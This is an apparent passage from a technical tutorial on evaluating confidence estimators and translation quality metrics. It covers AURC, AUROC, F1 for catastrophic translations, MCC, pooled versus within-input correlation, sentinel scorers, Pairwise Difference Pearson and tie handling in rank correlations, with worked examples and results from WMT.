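Two estimators with the same rank correlation can have different curves. Outputs A to F, used earlier to calculate ρ, have qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. Estimator 1, from that example, swaps B with C and D with E in its ranking. Estimator 2 swaps A with B and E with F. Both have a ρ of 0.886 and a τ of 0.733. The table shows the average quality of the outputs each estimator would keep.

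| Outputs accepted | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.690 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

After one rejection, the remaining outputs have an average quality of 0.75 under estimator 1 and 0.69 under estimator 2, because estimator 2 rejects E and keeps F, the worst output. Swapping E with F lowers ρ as much as swapping A with B, although E and F differ in quality by 0.30 and A and B by only 0.05. After two rejections, the average quality is higher under estimator 2.

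The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is 0.190 for estimator 1 and 0.187 for estimator 2, so by this measure estimator 2, which keeps F after the first rejection, does slightly better. A user who knows roughly how many outputs to reject should compare the estimators' risk at that level of coverage.

AURC also depends on the primary model. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to a closely related measure, the area under the curve of accuracy on the remaining answers. If every answer has a quality between 0.9 and 1, this area is large for any confidence score, even a random one.

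One correction is to subtract the smallest possible AURC, as Moon and colleagues did for their ranking loss. The prediction-rejection ratio, which Stacey and colleagues used to compare probes, also takes random rejection into account:

PRR = (AURC of random rejection − AURC of the estimator) / (AURC of random rejection − AURC of the perfect order).

For the six outputs, random rejection leaves the risk at 0.358 on average, and the perfect order has an AURC of 0.169. The ratio is 0.89 for estimator 1 and 0.90 for estimator 2. Unlike ρ, the ratio reflects how much worse one output is than another, but it still averages over every threshold.

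### Equal AUROC, different errors found

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, has the same weakness. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of good outputs flagged as the threshold moves. Garland and Berger (2026) point out in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* that two curves with different shapes can have the same area if they cross.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One estimator gives 50 of the errors lower confidence than every correct output but scatters the other 50 at random among the correct ones. Another scatters all 100 errors at random among the less confident half of the correct outputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.75 and a ρ of about 0.26.

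A reviewer with time to check 50 outputs would find 50 errors with the cautious estimator and about nine with the broad one. If the reviewer has to find every error, the broad estimator is better because it requires checking at most 550 outputs, whereas the cautious one requires checking nearly all 1,000.

### Catastrophic translations

The worst outputs often do the most harm, and a high rank correlation can hide a failure to detect them.

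*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic scorers detect extremely bad translations. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 100, with 0 meaning "broken" and 33 "flawed", and scores below 10 counted as catastrophic. Basic problems included writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic, using Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and mixing several languages when translating into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal.

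The measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic, with recall, the share of catastrophic translations that the scorer flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Each scorer's threshold is the one that gave the best F1 on the test data. In practice, a user would have to choose the threshold in advance and would probably get a lower F1. The table gives F1 in percent for translations from English. The second human rater's scores show how well a person could predict the first rater's catastrophic cases.

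| Scorer | Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 17 | 41 | 9 |
| Scorer that sees only the source text | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

The metric chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On Serbian, its F1 was 17%, against 73% for Claude 4, a general-purpose language model that rated translations without a reference. Yet chrF agreed much more with human raters on how to order translations of the same text. The average share of pairs that the scorer and the raters put in the same order, adjusted for ties, was 0.554 for chrF and 0.352 for Claude 4.

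The agreement is an average over 14 language pairs, but the F1 figures are for Serbian alone. Over the six pairs in the table, the average F1 is 49% for Claude 4 and 33% for chrF, a smaller gap than for Serbian. chrF also needs a reference translation, so it couldn't serve as a confidence estimator for new text.

The reason chrF did so badly on Serbian is unclear, since a translation in Latin letters should share very few characters with a Cyrillic reference and therefore score low. Perhaps raters accepted some of the Latin-script translations, in which case chrF's low scores for them were false alarms.

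The F1 scores on Arabic make the scorers look much better than they are. Flagging every translation gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *p* of translations that are catastrophic, so F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Many scorers, including the one that never sees the translation, had an F1 of exactly 76%, which is what flagging everything would achieve if about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. Claude's 77% and chrF's 80% are barely higher, while the second human rater reached 98%.

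On Estonian and Russian, even the second rater had a low F1, so the two raters seldom agreed on which translations were catastrophic. This makes the automatic methods' low scores hard to interpret for these languages. Serbian and Bhojpuri provide the clearest comparison, because the raters mostly agreed and flagging every translation would have given a low F1.

### Finding translations without errors

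A publisher may want to know which translations need no correction. WMT (2026) added a separate task for this, in which entrants label each translation as error-free or not, without using a reference. A translation counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 out of 100 and the raters marked no errors in it.

The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which WMT chose because one label will probably be much more common than the other. Let TP and FP be the numbers of translations that an entrant correctly and wrongly labels error-free, and TN and FN the numbers that it correctly and wrongly labels as having errors. Then

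MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is Pearson's *r* between the predicted and true labels, with 1 for error-free translations and 0 for the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are error-free. If an entrant labels 100 translations error-free and 60 of those labels are correct, it is correct on 92% of all translations and its MCC is 0.56. One of WMT's baselines labels every translation as having errors. It would be correct on 90% of them, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

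MCC depends on the threshold that turns a quality score into a label, so a good ranking can still lead to poor labels. Garland and Berger encountered this while developing Pterodactyl, when two versions had similar AUROCs. One had a slightly higher MCC at its best threshold, but the other's MCC stayed close to its best over a much wider range of thresholds.

They looked for prompts with such a wide range because the 2026 raters used a new procedure, and the best threshold for the 2025 ratings might no longer be right. This makes the predictions slightly less accurate on the old data but reduces the loss if the threshold is wrong. WMT warned entrants not to apply the cutoff of 85 to scores from other sources without checking it.

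### How much human rating does a metric save?

Researchers also use automatic metrics to find out which of two translation systems is better. People usually rate only some of the texts, while a metric can score them all. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose judging a metric by how many human ratings it makes unnecessary.

Their method starts with the average difference between the two systems' human scores on the rated texts. It then adjusts this for how the rated texts differ from the rest:

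estimate = human difference + λ × (metric difference on unrated texts − metric difference on rated texts).

Suppose the difference between two systems is 2 points in human ratings, and the difference in metric scores is 5 on the rated texts and 6 on the others. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 2.5. If the metric inflates one system's score by the same amount on every text, that bias cancels out. For any fixed λ, if the rated texts are chosen at random, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased, and the metric affects only the estimate's precision.

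When unrated texts far outnumber rated ones and λ is set to its best value, the share of human ratings saved is about *r*². Here *r* is the Pearson correlation, across texts, between the two systems' difference in human rating and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves only about 9%. The proposed measure, the prediction-powered saving ratio, averages *r*² over all pairs of systems.

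In tests on past WMT data, 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model metric, contained the true difference between two systems just 30% of the time or so. Combining GEMBA scores with human ratings brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric with an *r* of −0.63 saves as many ratings as one with 0.63. The method can use the negative correlation by making λ negative. But someone who used the same metric as a confidence score to choose between the two systems' translations of a text would tend to pick the worse one.

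## Which outputs are compared: pooled and within-input correlation

Test sets for confidence estimators often contain several outputs for each input, such as translations of one text by different systems or repeated answers to one question. Researchers can compute a correlation over all the outputs together or only among outputs for the same input, and the two results can have opposite signs.

Suppose *N* primary models, which translation researchers call systems, each produce one output for each of *M* inputs. Let *c* be any correlation coefficient, such as ρ, τ or Pearson's *r*. There are three common ways to group the outputs:

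- The pooled correlation is *c* over all *N* × *M* outputs at once.
- The within-input correlation is (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c_M*)/*M*, where *c_j* is the correlation among the *N* outputs for input *j*.
- The within-system correlation is the average over systems instead, where each correlation covers the *M* outputs of one system.

The names vary between papers. Gao and colleagues, for example, call the three groupings global, input level and item level. A system-level correlation differs from all three because it is computed on each system's average score over all inputs.

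### Good overall, backwards on every input

In this example, three systems each produce an output for an easy input and a hard one.

| Input | System | Quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 0.80 |
| Easy | B | 85 | 0.85 |
| Easy | C | 80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | A | 40 | 0.30 |
| Hard | B | 35 | 0.35 |
| Hard | C | 30 | 0.40 |

For each input, the estimator ranks the three outputs in reverse order of quality, so the within-input ρ is −1. Someone who used it to choose among the three systems would always get the worst output. Over all six outputs, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so the pooled ρ is 1 − 96/210 = 0.54, and the pooled Pearson's *r* is 0.95. The within-system ρ is 1, because every system's output for the easy input is better and has higher confidence.

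The six outputs make 15 pairs. The estimator misorders all six pairs from the same input and correctly orders all nine pairs from different inputs. In a real test, pairs from different inputs are far more common. With *N* systems and *M* inputs, the share of same-input pairs is (*N* − 1)/(*NM* − 1), which is about one in 1,000 for 20 systems and 1,000 inputs. If an estimator got every same-input pair wrong instead of right, its pooled τ would fall by only about 0.002.

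An estimator can therefore get a high pooled correlation just by estimating how hard each input is. If it gave 0.85 to all three outputs for the easy input and 0.35 to all three for the hard one, its pooled ρ would be 0.88, higher than before. Its within-input correlation would be undefined because the scores don't vary within an input, and researchers usually count this as 0. The pooled Pearson's *r* of such an estimator can be at most the square root of the between-input share of the variance in quality. That share is 97% here, so the limit is 0.99.

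An estimator that uses only the input gives the same score to every output for that input, so it cannot rank those outputs. This applies to a probe on a language model's hidden state at the end of the question, even if the probe has a high AUROC across questions.

### Scorers that never see the translation

WMT has changed its grouping of translations several times. In its early competitions for automatic metrics, raters ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so translations of different sentences could not be compared. Later raters scored each translation separately, which made such comparisons possible. The organisers pooled all translations in 2021, arguing that the other groupings gave only a partial view. They used all three groupings in 2022 and returned to pooling in 2023.

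*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) tests this choice with sentinels, scorers deliberately denied information needed to judge quality. One sentinel receives only the source text and another only the reference translation, so neither has any information about the translation it scores. A third receives only the translation, so it can assess fluency but not faithfulness to the source.

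All three sentinels have the same design, a multilingual encoder with a small network on top. Perrella and colleagues trained them to predict human ratings from WMT competitions between 2017 and 2022, using squared error as the loss. They then added the sentinels to the 2023 results and recomputed the correlations. The table shows Pearson's *r* with human ratings for Chinese–English. XCOMET-Ensemble is a metric trained on human ratings, and GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to find errors.

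| Scorer | Pooled | Within-input | Within-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.610 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.442 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.263 | 0.020 |

All three sentinels beat GEMBA-MQM and COMETKiwi on the pooled and within-system correlations. GEMBA-MQM tied for first among all the metrics on the within-input correlation. Perrella and colleagues suggest that it does relatively badly on the other two correlations because it was never trained on human ratings, and so could not learn which kinds of text usually get low ones.

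The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so its pooled *r* can't exceed the square root of the share of variance in the human ratings that comes from differences between texts. Its *r* is 0.540, so that share is at least 29%.

Grouping also explains why, in the 2023 competition, a metric called prismSrc correlated moderately with the ratings of individual translations but negatively with the ratings of whole systems. On English–German, its pooled *r* was 0.425, almost the same as the 0.432 of COMET, a widely used trained metric. Within inputs, its correlation was only 0.102, while COMET's was 0.508. The pooled correlation of prismSrc came mostly from comparisons between translations of different texts.

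### Do the best metrics also judge difficulty?

Trained metrics may use the same shortcuts as the sentinels. Across all the Chinese–English translations, XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human ratings (0.650). Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that part of this similarity is unsurprising, because the two models have similar designs and learned from much of the same data.

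Text length is one possible shortcut. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so a metric can reduce its training loss by giving them lower scores. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, although human raters considered many of them perfect or nearly perfect.

Perrella and colleagues call such patterns spurious because a text's length doesn't make its translation bad. But difficulty is real evidence about the quality of an unchecked translation, just as a patient's age is evidence about their health. Relying on difficulty becomes a problem when a test is meant to measure whether a metric gives a high score to a good translation of a difficult text.

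Confidence signals from language models also correlate with problem difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. They tested several signals on two sets of 500 mathematics problems. One was how often the model's answer changed when they reworded or reformatted the problem in seven ways. Its average Spearman correlation with difficulty was 0.557 on one set and 0.532 on the other. For semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, the correlations were 0.508 and 0.509.

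A model tends to make errors on problems that other models find difficult, so some correlation is expected. But when Bao and colleagues kept only the problems the model had answered correctly, the correlations for rewording were still 0.550 and 0.423. A model's answers to a hard problem can therefore be unstable even when its original answer is right. Both signals give one score per problem, so they can't help choose among several answers to the same problem.

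### The 2024 English–German results

The WMT organisers included the sentinels in their 2024 competition. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared several ways of ranking the 26 metrics on the competition's English–German data. The table shows some of their correlations, with each metric's rank in brackets. The last column shows their own measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP).

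| Scorer | Pooled Pearson | Within-input Pearson | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.443 (1) |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | 0.336 (7) | 0.379 (5) | 0.349 (6) |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.223 (16) |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| COMETKiwi | 0.229 (16) | 0.244 (17) | 0.288 (11) |
| chrF | 0.142 (25) | 0.220 (20) | 0.192 (21) |

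On English–German, the source-only sentinel, which had no access to the translations, ranked 13th of 26 by pooled correlation, three places above COMETKiwi. Its within-input correlation was zero. The sentinel ranked below COMETKiwi by pooled correlation on the other two language pairs, placing 14th to COMETKiwi's 13th on English–Spanish and 20th to its 10th on Japanese–Chinese.

These are Pearson correlations, but rank correlations have the same problem. A scorer that gives every translation of a text the same score can't rank those translations, but it can still rank the texts usefully. When Perrella and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with Kendall's τ, the sentinels again ranked lower by within-input correlation than by pooled correlation. In one language pair, the translation-only sentinel had the eighth-highest pooled τ but only the 17th-highest within-input τ.

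### Pairwise Difference Pearson

DiIanni and Deutsch wanted a measure that compares only translations of the same text but still uses all the texts at once. PDP takes three steps:

1. For every pair of outputs for the same input, subtract one confidence from the other, and subtract the qualities in the same order. Include each pair in both orders, so that the result doesn't depend on which output comes first.
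2. Put the differences from all inputs into one list.
3. Compute Pearson's *r* between the confidence differences and the quality differences.

Since each difference appears once with each sign, the averages are zero, and the formula becomes

PDP = ΣΔ*x*Δ*y* / √(Σ(Δ*x*)² Σ(Δ*y*)²),

where Δ*x* is a difference in confidence, Δ*y* is the matching difference in quality, and the sums cover all pairs from the same input. In the example with the easy and hard inputs, a quality difference of 5 always comes with a confidence difference of −0.05, so PDP is −1.

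DiIanni and Deutsch prove that Pearson's *r* between two sets of scores equals Pearson's *r* between all their pairwise differences. Pooled *r* is therefore a correlation between differences, nearly all of which compare outputs for different inputs. PDP uses only the differences between outputs for the same input.

When every input has the same number of outputs, the same algebra gives a simpler way to compute PDP, which is to subtract each input's average confidence and average quality from the scores of its outputs and then compute the pooled *r*. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers the scores of all the outputs for an input by the same amount.

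Averaging a separate correlation for each input also removes the effect of input difficulty, but it gives every input the same weight. Suppose the outputs for one input have qualities of 100, 100 and 99 and confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, and those for another have qualities of 90, 60 and 30 and confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The first input's correlation is −1 because the estimator gets a one-point difference in quality wrong, and the second's is 1. The average is 0, although the estimator gets every large difference right. PDP is 0.999, because the first input's differences are tiny compared with the second's.

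### Why give up ranks?

Kendall's τ would also average to 0 in this example. A rank measure doesn't reflect how strong a preference is, so a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal translations and count as much as a large one. DiIanni and Deutsch stopped using ranks for this reason.

They tested the difference on the 2024 English–German data, in which professional raters had marked each error and its severity. For each category of error, they used the raters' marks to build a perfect detector of that category alone. They then scored the detectors with PDP and with tie-calibrated accuracy, a rank measure that credits correctly ordered pairs and correctly predicted ties.

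The raters had marked 1,884 punctuation errors with an average weight of 0.14, and 39 outputs that were not translations, each with a weight of 25. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranked the punctuation detector third and the non-translation detector 16th, while PDP ranked them 15th and second. Across all categories, the detectors' PDP had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average weight of the errors they detected, compared with 0.30 for tie-calibrated accuracy. Tie-calibrated accuracy, a rank measure, depended more on the number of errors.

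PDP's advantage depends on those weights being sensible. PDP is closer to what users need if a missing translation is much worse for them than a punctuation error. DiIanni and Deutsch note that PDP assumes consistent scoring variance between raters. If raters use the scale inconsistently, the sizes of the differences between scores are less reliable than the order of the scores.

### One extreme output can dominate

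Squared differences give extreme outputs great influence on PDP. Suppose 100 inputs have two outputs each, with quality always differing by 2 and confidence by 0.02. The estimator prefers the better output for 50 inputs and the worse one for the other 50, no better than tossing a coin. For one more input, the qualities differ by 60 and the confidences by 0.60, and the estimator is right. Its average τ over the 101 inputs is 0.01. But the 50 right and 50 wrong choices cancel out in the numerator of PDP, so that

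PDP = (60 × 0.60) / √((100 × 2² + 60²)(100 × 0.02² + 0.60²)) = 36/40 = 0.90.

If the extreme output is terrible, detecting it may deserve a lot of credit, but a PDP of 0.90 would still mislead someone who expects help with the other 100 inputs. If a rater mistyped its score, the result is meaningless.

DiIanni and Deutsch confirmed this weakness by altering the human scores and measuring how well the altered scores agreed with the originals. A single extreme value reduced pooled Pearson and PDP more than it reduced the other measures. Random noise in every score and favouring one system reduced them less. When they picked a random amount for each text and added it to the scores of all its translations, only the pooled correlation changed. They argue that outliers are the smaller problem because people can find them by inspecting the data, or limit their effect by capping extreme scores.

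Like Pearson's *r* itself, PDP can also change if someone rescales the confidences without changing their order.

PDP doesn't always rank the translation-only sentinel near the bottom. Switching from tie-calibrated accuracy to PDP moved the sentinel down from 6th to 16th on English–German and from 12th to 21st on Japanese–Chinese, but up from 10th to 7th on English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch trust the Spanish result less because many of those translations had perfect human scores. Some of the sentinel's score can also be legitimate, since fluency is part of quality.

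### Two competitions, two measures

By November 2026, PDP was the official measure for scoring individual translations at that year's WMT competition. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, calls the official version "screen-based". The term probably refers to how human ratings were collected: according to WMT (2026), raters saw three systems' outputs at once. A screen-based measure would then compare only translations that a rater had seen together.

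Small groups like this are a good reason to combine the differences. With three outputs and no ties, ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so a single swap changes the result for one screen a lot. PDP uses the sizes of the differences and gives little weight to screens where all three translations are almost equally good.

The speech translation conference IWSLT kept a rank measure for its 2026 competition. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* explains that the measure is Kendall's τ-b, computed among the available translations of each source segment and then averaged over the segments. According to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, its purpose is to measure how well a metric selects the best translation of a single source.

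Both competitions therefore compare outputs for the same input, but they disagree on whether a large difference in quality should count for more than a small one. With τ-b, one extreme output can't raise an estimator's score much, but misordering two nearly equal translations can lower the score as much as preferring a disastrous translation to a perfect one.

### Matching the grouping to the decision

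When an application produces one output per input and sends the outputs with the lowest confidence scores to a human reviewer, it compares outputs for different inputs. Pooled correlation is the right choice here, and an estimator is useful even if it only detects how difficult each input is. For example, if a legal text is much harder to translate than a weather report, the reviewer's time is better spent on the legal translation.

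The pooled outputs should come only from the system in use. If the pool includes several systems, an estimator can also raise its correlation by recognising which systems are better, which doesn't help someone who uses only one. For a single system, the pooled correlation is the same as the within-system correlation.

On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the source-only sentinel had an average within-system correlation of 0.561, compared with 0.388 for COMETKiwi. It would probably have worked better for sorting one system's translations for review. But because it uses only the source text, it would have given an empty output the same score as a perfect translation. Developers can include a source-only scorer as a baseline to measure how much their estimator gains from using the output.

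Difficulty is less useful when the reviewer is another model that may also fail. Bao and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models on 200 problems. On the hardest 33, GPT-5.4 got 33% right and the smaller models got none. On the next 35, it got 69% right and they got 23%, so its advantage was larger. On the easiest 95, it did slightly worse.

They therefore tried sending only problems of intermediate uncertainty to a stronger model. They tested four cases, combining two smaller models with two limits on how many problems to send. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points over the best alternative they tested. Three of the gains were below one point, and in three of the cases the best alternative was to choose problems at random.

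A within-input correlation or PDP is the right measure for an estimator that will be used to choose among several outputs for one input. A high pooled correlation can't establish that the estimator does this well, even though pooled results tend to be more repeatable. Gao and colleagues used a permutation test to measure how clearly each kind of correlation separates pairs of metrics. With Pearson's *r*, the average *p*-value was 0.107 for pooled correlations, 0.128 for within-input and 0.168 for within-system, where a lower value means clearer separation. Pooled correlations are only slightly ahead of within-input ones, and this is no advantage if they are separating metrics by how well they judge difficulty.

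Perrella and colleagues point out that within-input measures don't test whether a metric can distinguish good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. An estimator could order the outputs for every input perfectly and still score a terrible translation of one text above an excellent translation of another.

Rank correlations also depend on the whole order, while a user who keeps one output cares only about which output is ranked first. Suppose four outputs have qualities of 90, 80, 70 and 60. One estimator swaps the best two and another swaps the worst two. Both have a τ of 0.67 and a ρ of 0.80, but the first selects the output with a quality of 80 and the second selects the one with 90. The average quality of the selected outputs measures this difference directly.

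Some applications make both kinds of decision. A system might sample ten answers to a question, keep the one with the highest confidence, and show it only if that confidence is high enough. Testing this system requires a within-input measure over the ten answers to each question and a pooled measure over the answers it keeps.

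## Ties, narrow quality ranges and noisy labels

A rank correlation depends on the test data as well as on the estimator. Even if the estimator stays the same, the correlation can change with the number of equally good outputs, the spread of quality across all outputs and the accuracy of the ratings.

### Equal quality and equal confidence

As translation systems improve, raters find more translations without errors and give them all the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined the 2022 WMT ratings, for which professional translators had marked errors. When two systems translated the same text from English to German, the human scores were equal 53% of the time, usually because neither translation had an error. Metric-X, which predicts a number with many decimal places, gave equal scores to only 0.7% of the pairs, while GEMBA with GPT-4, which uses only a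 few different values, gave equal scores to 69.6%.

Besides the *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, let *T*_q be the number of pairs tied only in quality, *T*_c the number tied only in confidence, and *T*_qc the number tied in both. All five add up to the total number of pairs, *P*. Kendall's τ without an adjustment for ties (τ-a), the adjusted τ-b and a third measure, pairwise accuracy, are then

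τ-a = (*C* − *D*) / *P*,

τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*_q)(*C* + *D* + *T*_c)),

pairwise accuracy = (*C* + *T*_qc) / *P*.

Pairwise accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues propose, is the only one of the three that gives credit for correctly predicting a tie. In their example, six outputs have qualities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A coarse estimator gives them confidences of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and an evenly spaced one gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a clustered estimator gives 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.90.

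| Estimator | *C* | *D* | *T*_q | *T*_qc | τ-a | τ-b | Pairwise accuracy | After tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Evenly spaced | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Clustered | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Even an exact copy of the quality scores would have a τ-a of only 0.60, because the six pairs tied in quality count in the denominator. τ-b is almost the same for all three estimators, but the coarse one has by far the highest pairwise accuracy, with 14 of the 15 pairs right.

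The last column shows the effect of tie calibration, which lets metrics with many decimal places predict ties by treating two confidences as tied if they differ by at most a threshold ε. Researchers choose the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. With an ε of 0.03, the clustered estimator gets every pair right. No ε achieves this for the evenly spaced estimator, because any ε large enough to tie all four equal outputs also ties some unequal ones.

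Whether an estimator should get credit for predicting ties depends on its use. If it is used to pick the best of the six outputs, ranking equally good outputs in an arbitrary order does no harm. The coarse estimator would pick the one with a quality of 1, while the other two estimators would pick the one with a quality of 2. Somers' *D*, the asymmetric version of Kendall's τ, leaves out pairs of equal quality, so it is 1 for the evenly spaced estimator and 0.78 for the coarse one. Predicting ties is more useful for finding out whether a new translation is any better than the old one.

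The best threshold ε can also change with the data. Deutsch and colleagues chose ε for the metric BLEURT on one year's ratings and applied it to another year's. On English–German, this changed the accuracy by about 2%. On Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer, perhaps because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%.

### Constant scores

A within-input correlation is undefined when an estimator gives every output the same confidence, because Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ and τ-b all divide by a measure of the confidences' spread. It is also undefined when all the outputs have equal quality, but then the input is excluded for every estimator.

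Rank correlation is undefined for an input when an estimator gives all of its outputs the same score. Counting the undefined correlation as 0 penalises an estimator that correctly gives equal scores to equally good outputs. If researchers leave the input out of the average, an estimator can raise its average by giving constant scores to the outputs for difficult inputs. Suppose an estimator's correlation is 0.6 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, for an average of 0.3. If it gave constant scores for each input in the second half, those inputs would be left out and the average would rise to 0.6.

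The 2022 WMT results excluded such inputs. MaTESe, a metric that labels individual errors and often gives ties, averaged a τ-b of 0.281 over 773 inputs, while Metric-X averaged 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 inputs, Metric-X averaged 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues also rounded Metric-X's scores to a few levels, which greatly increased its average τ-b because many inputs were then excluded from the average.

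In other years, WMT used a version of τ that counted a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake. On the 2022 English–German data, GEMBA with GPT-4 ranks 15th of 18 metrics by this version, first by τ-b and sixth by tie-calibrated accuracy. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score under this version from −0.459 to about 0.15.

### BLEU and a scorer that gives only ties

Pairwise accuracy is always defined, but it has a high baseline when many outputs are equally good. A scorer that ties every pair is right only about the pairs that are tied in quality, so its accuracy equals the share of those pairs. The table shows results that DiIanni and Deutsch report for the 2024 English–German data. MetaMetrics had the highest accuracy of the 26 scorers. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

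| Scorer | Tie-calibrated accuracy | Within-input Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics | 0.542 | 0.419 |
| XCOMET | 0.530 | 0.404 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.467 | 0.244 |
| BLEU | 0.431 | 0.196 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.429 | 0.000 |

These two sentinels score every pair within a text as a tie, so 42.9% of the pairs must have had equal human scores. BLEU's accuracy was only 0.002 higher, although its within-input correlation of 0.196 indicates that its scores contain some information about the order. This is probably because a metric that often gets the order wrong is most accurate with a large ε, which turns most of its pairs into ties and brings its accuracy close to the sentinels'.

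With an accuracy of 0.542, MetaMetrics achieved only 20% of the possible improvement over a scorer that gives only ties. On English–Spanish, where many translations were perfect, the best metric had 0.689, which is 3% of the possible improvement over the sentinels' 0.680. Lavie and colleagues report an average of 0.193 for the source-only sentinel over 14 language pairs in 2025. Raters scored most of these pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes exact ties less common. Accuracies from different datasets are therefore hard to compare without the result for a scorer that gives only ties.

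Tie-calibrated accuracy also combines two abilities, detecting ties and ordering unequal translations. Deutsch and colleagues measured these separately for COMET-22 on English–German and found that the metric was better at detecting ties at almost every ε. Calibration tends to add ties between high-scoring translations, so a metric can gain accuracy by detecting pairs in which both translations are perfect.

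### When quality varies little

Suppose the quality of a translation system's outputs has a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimator's confidence is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20.4 points. Pearson's *r* between confidence and quality is then

20 / √(20² + 20.4²) = 0.70.

A better system makes fewer bad translations, and the standard deviation of its quality is only 10 points. The estimator's errors are as large as before, but *r* falls to

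10 / √(10² + 20.4²) = 0.44.

If quality and the errors are normally distributed, Spearman's ρ falls from 0.68 to 0.42 and Kendall's τ from 0.49 to 0.29. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. In general, if the standard deviation of quality changes by a factor *k* and the estimator's errors stay the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

An estimator will therefore tend to have a lower correlation on a strong primary model than on a weak one if the strong model's outputs vary less in quality, even if its predictions are just as accurate. To compare the two results, one can use the formula to convert them to the same spread. With *k* = 2, for example, 0.44 becomes 0.70 again. But the lower figure is still the relevant one for users of the strong model, because errors of 20 points make it hard to rank outputs that differ by only 10.

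The estimator's errors may also change with the primary model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, asked language models questions with one to six right answers. One confidence score, which needs no training, measured the agreement among repeated answers to a question. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, while this score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The score fell nearly three times as much for the 70B model as for the 8B one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the right answers and so alternate between them. In this case, converting the correlations to a common spread would not make the two models comparable.

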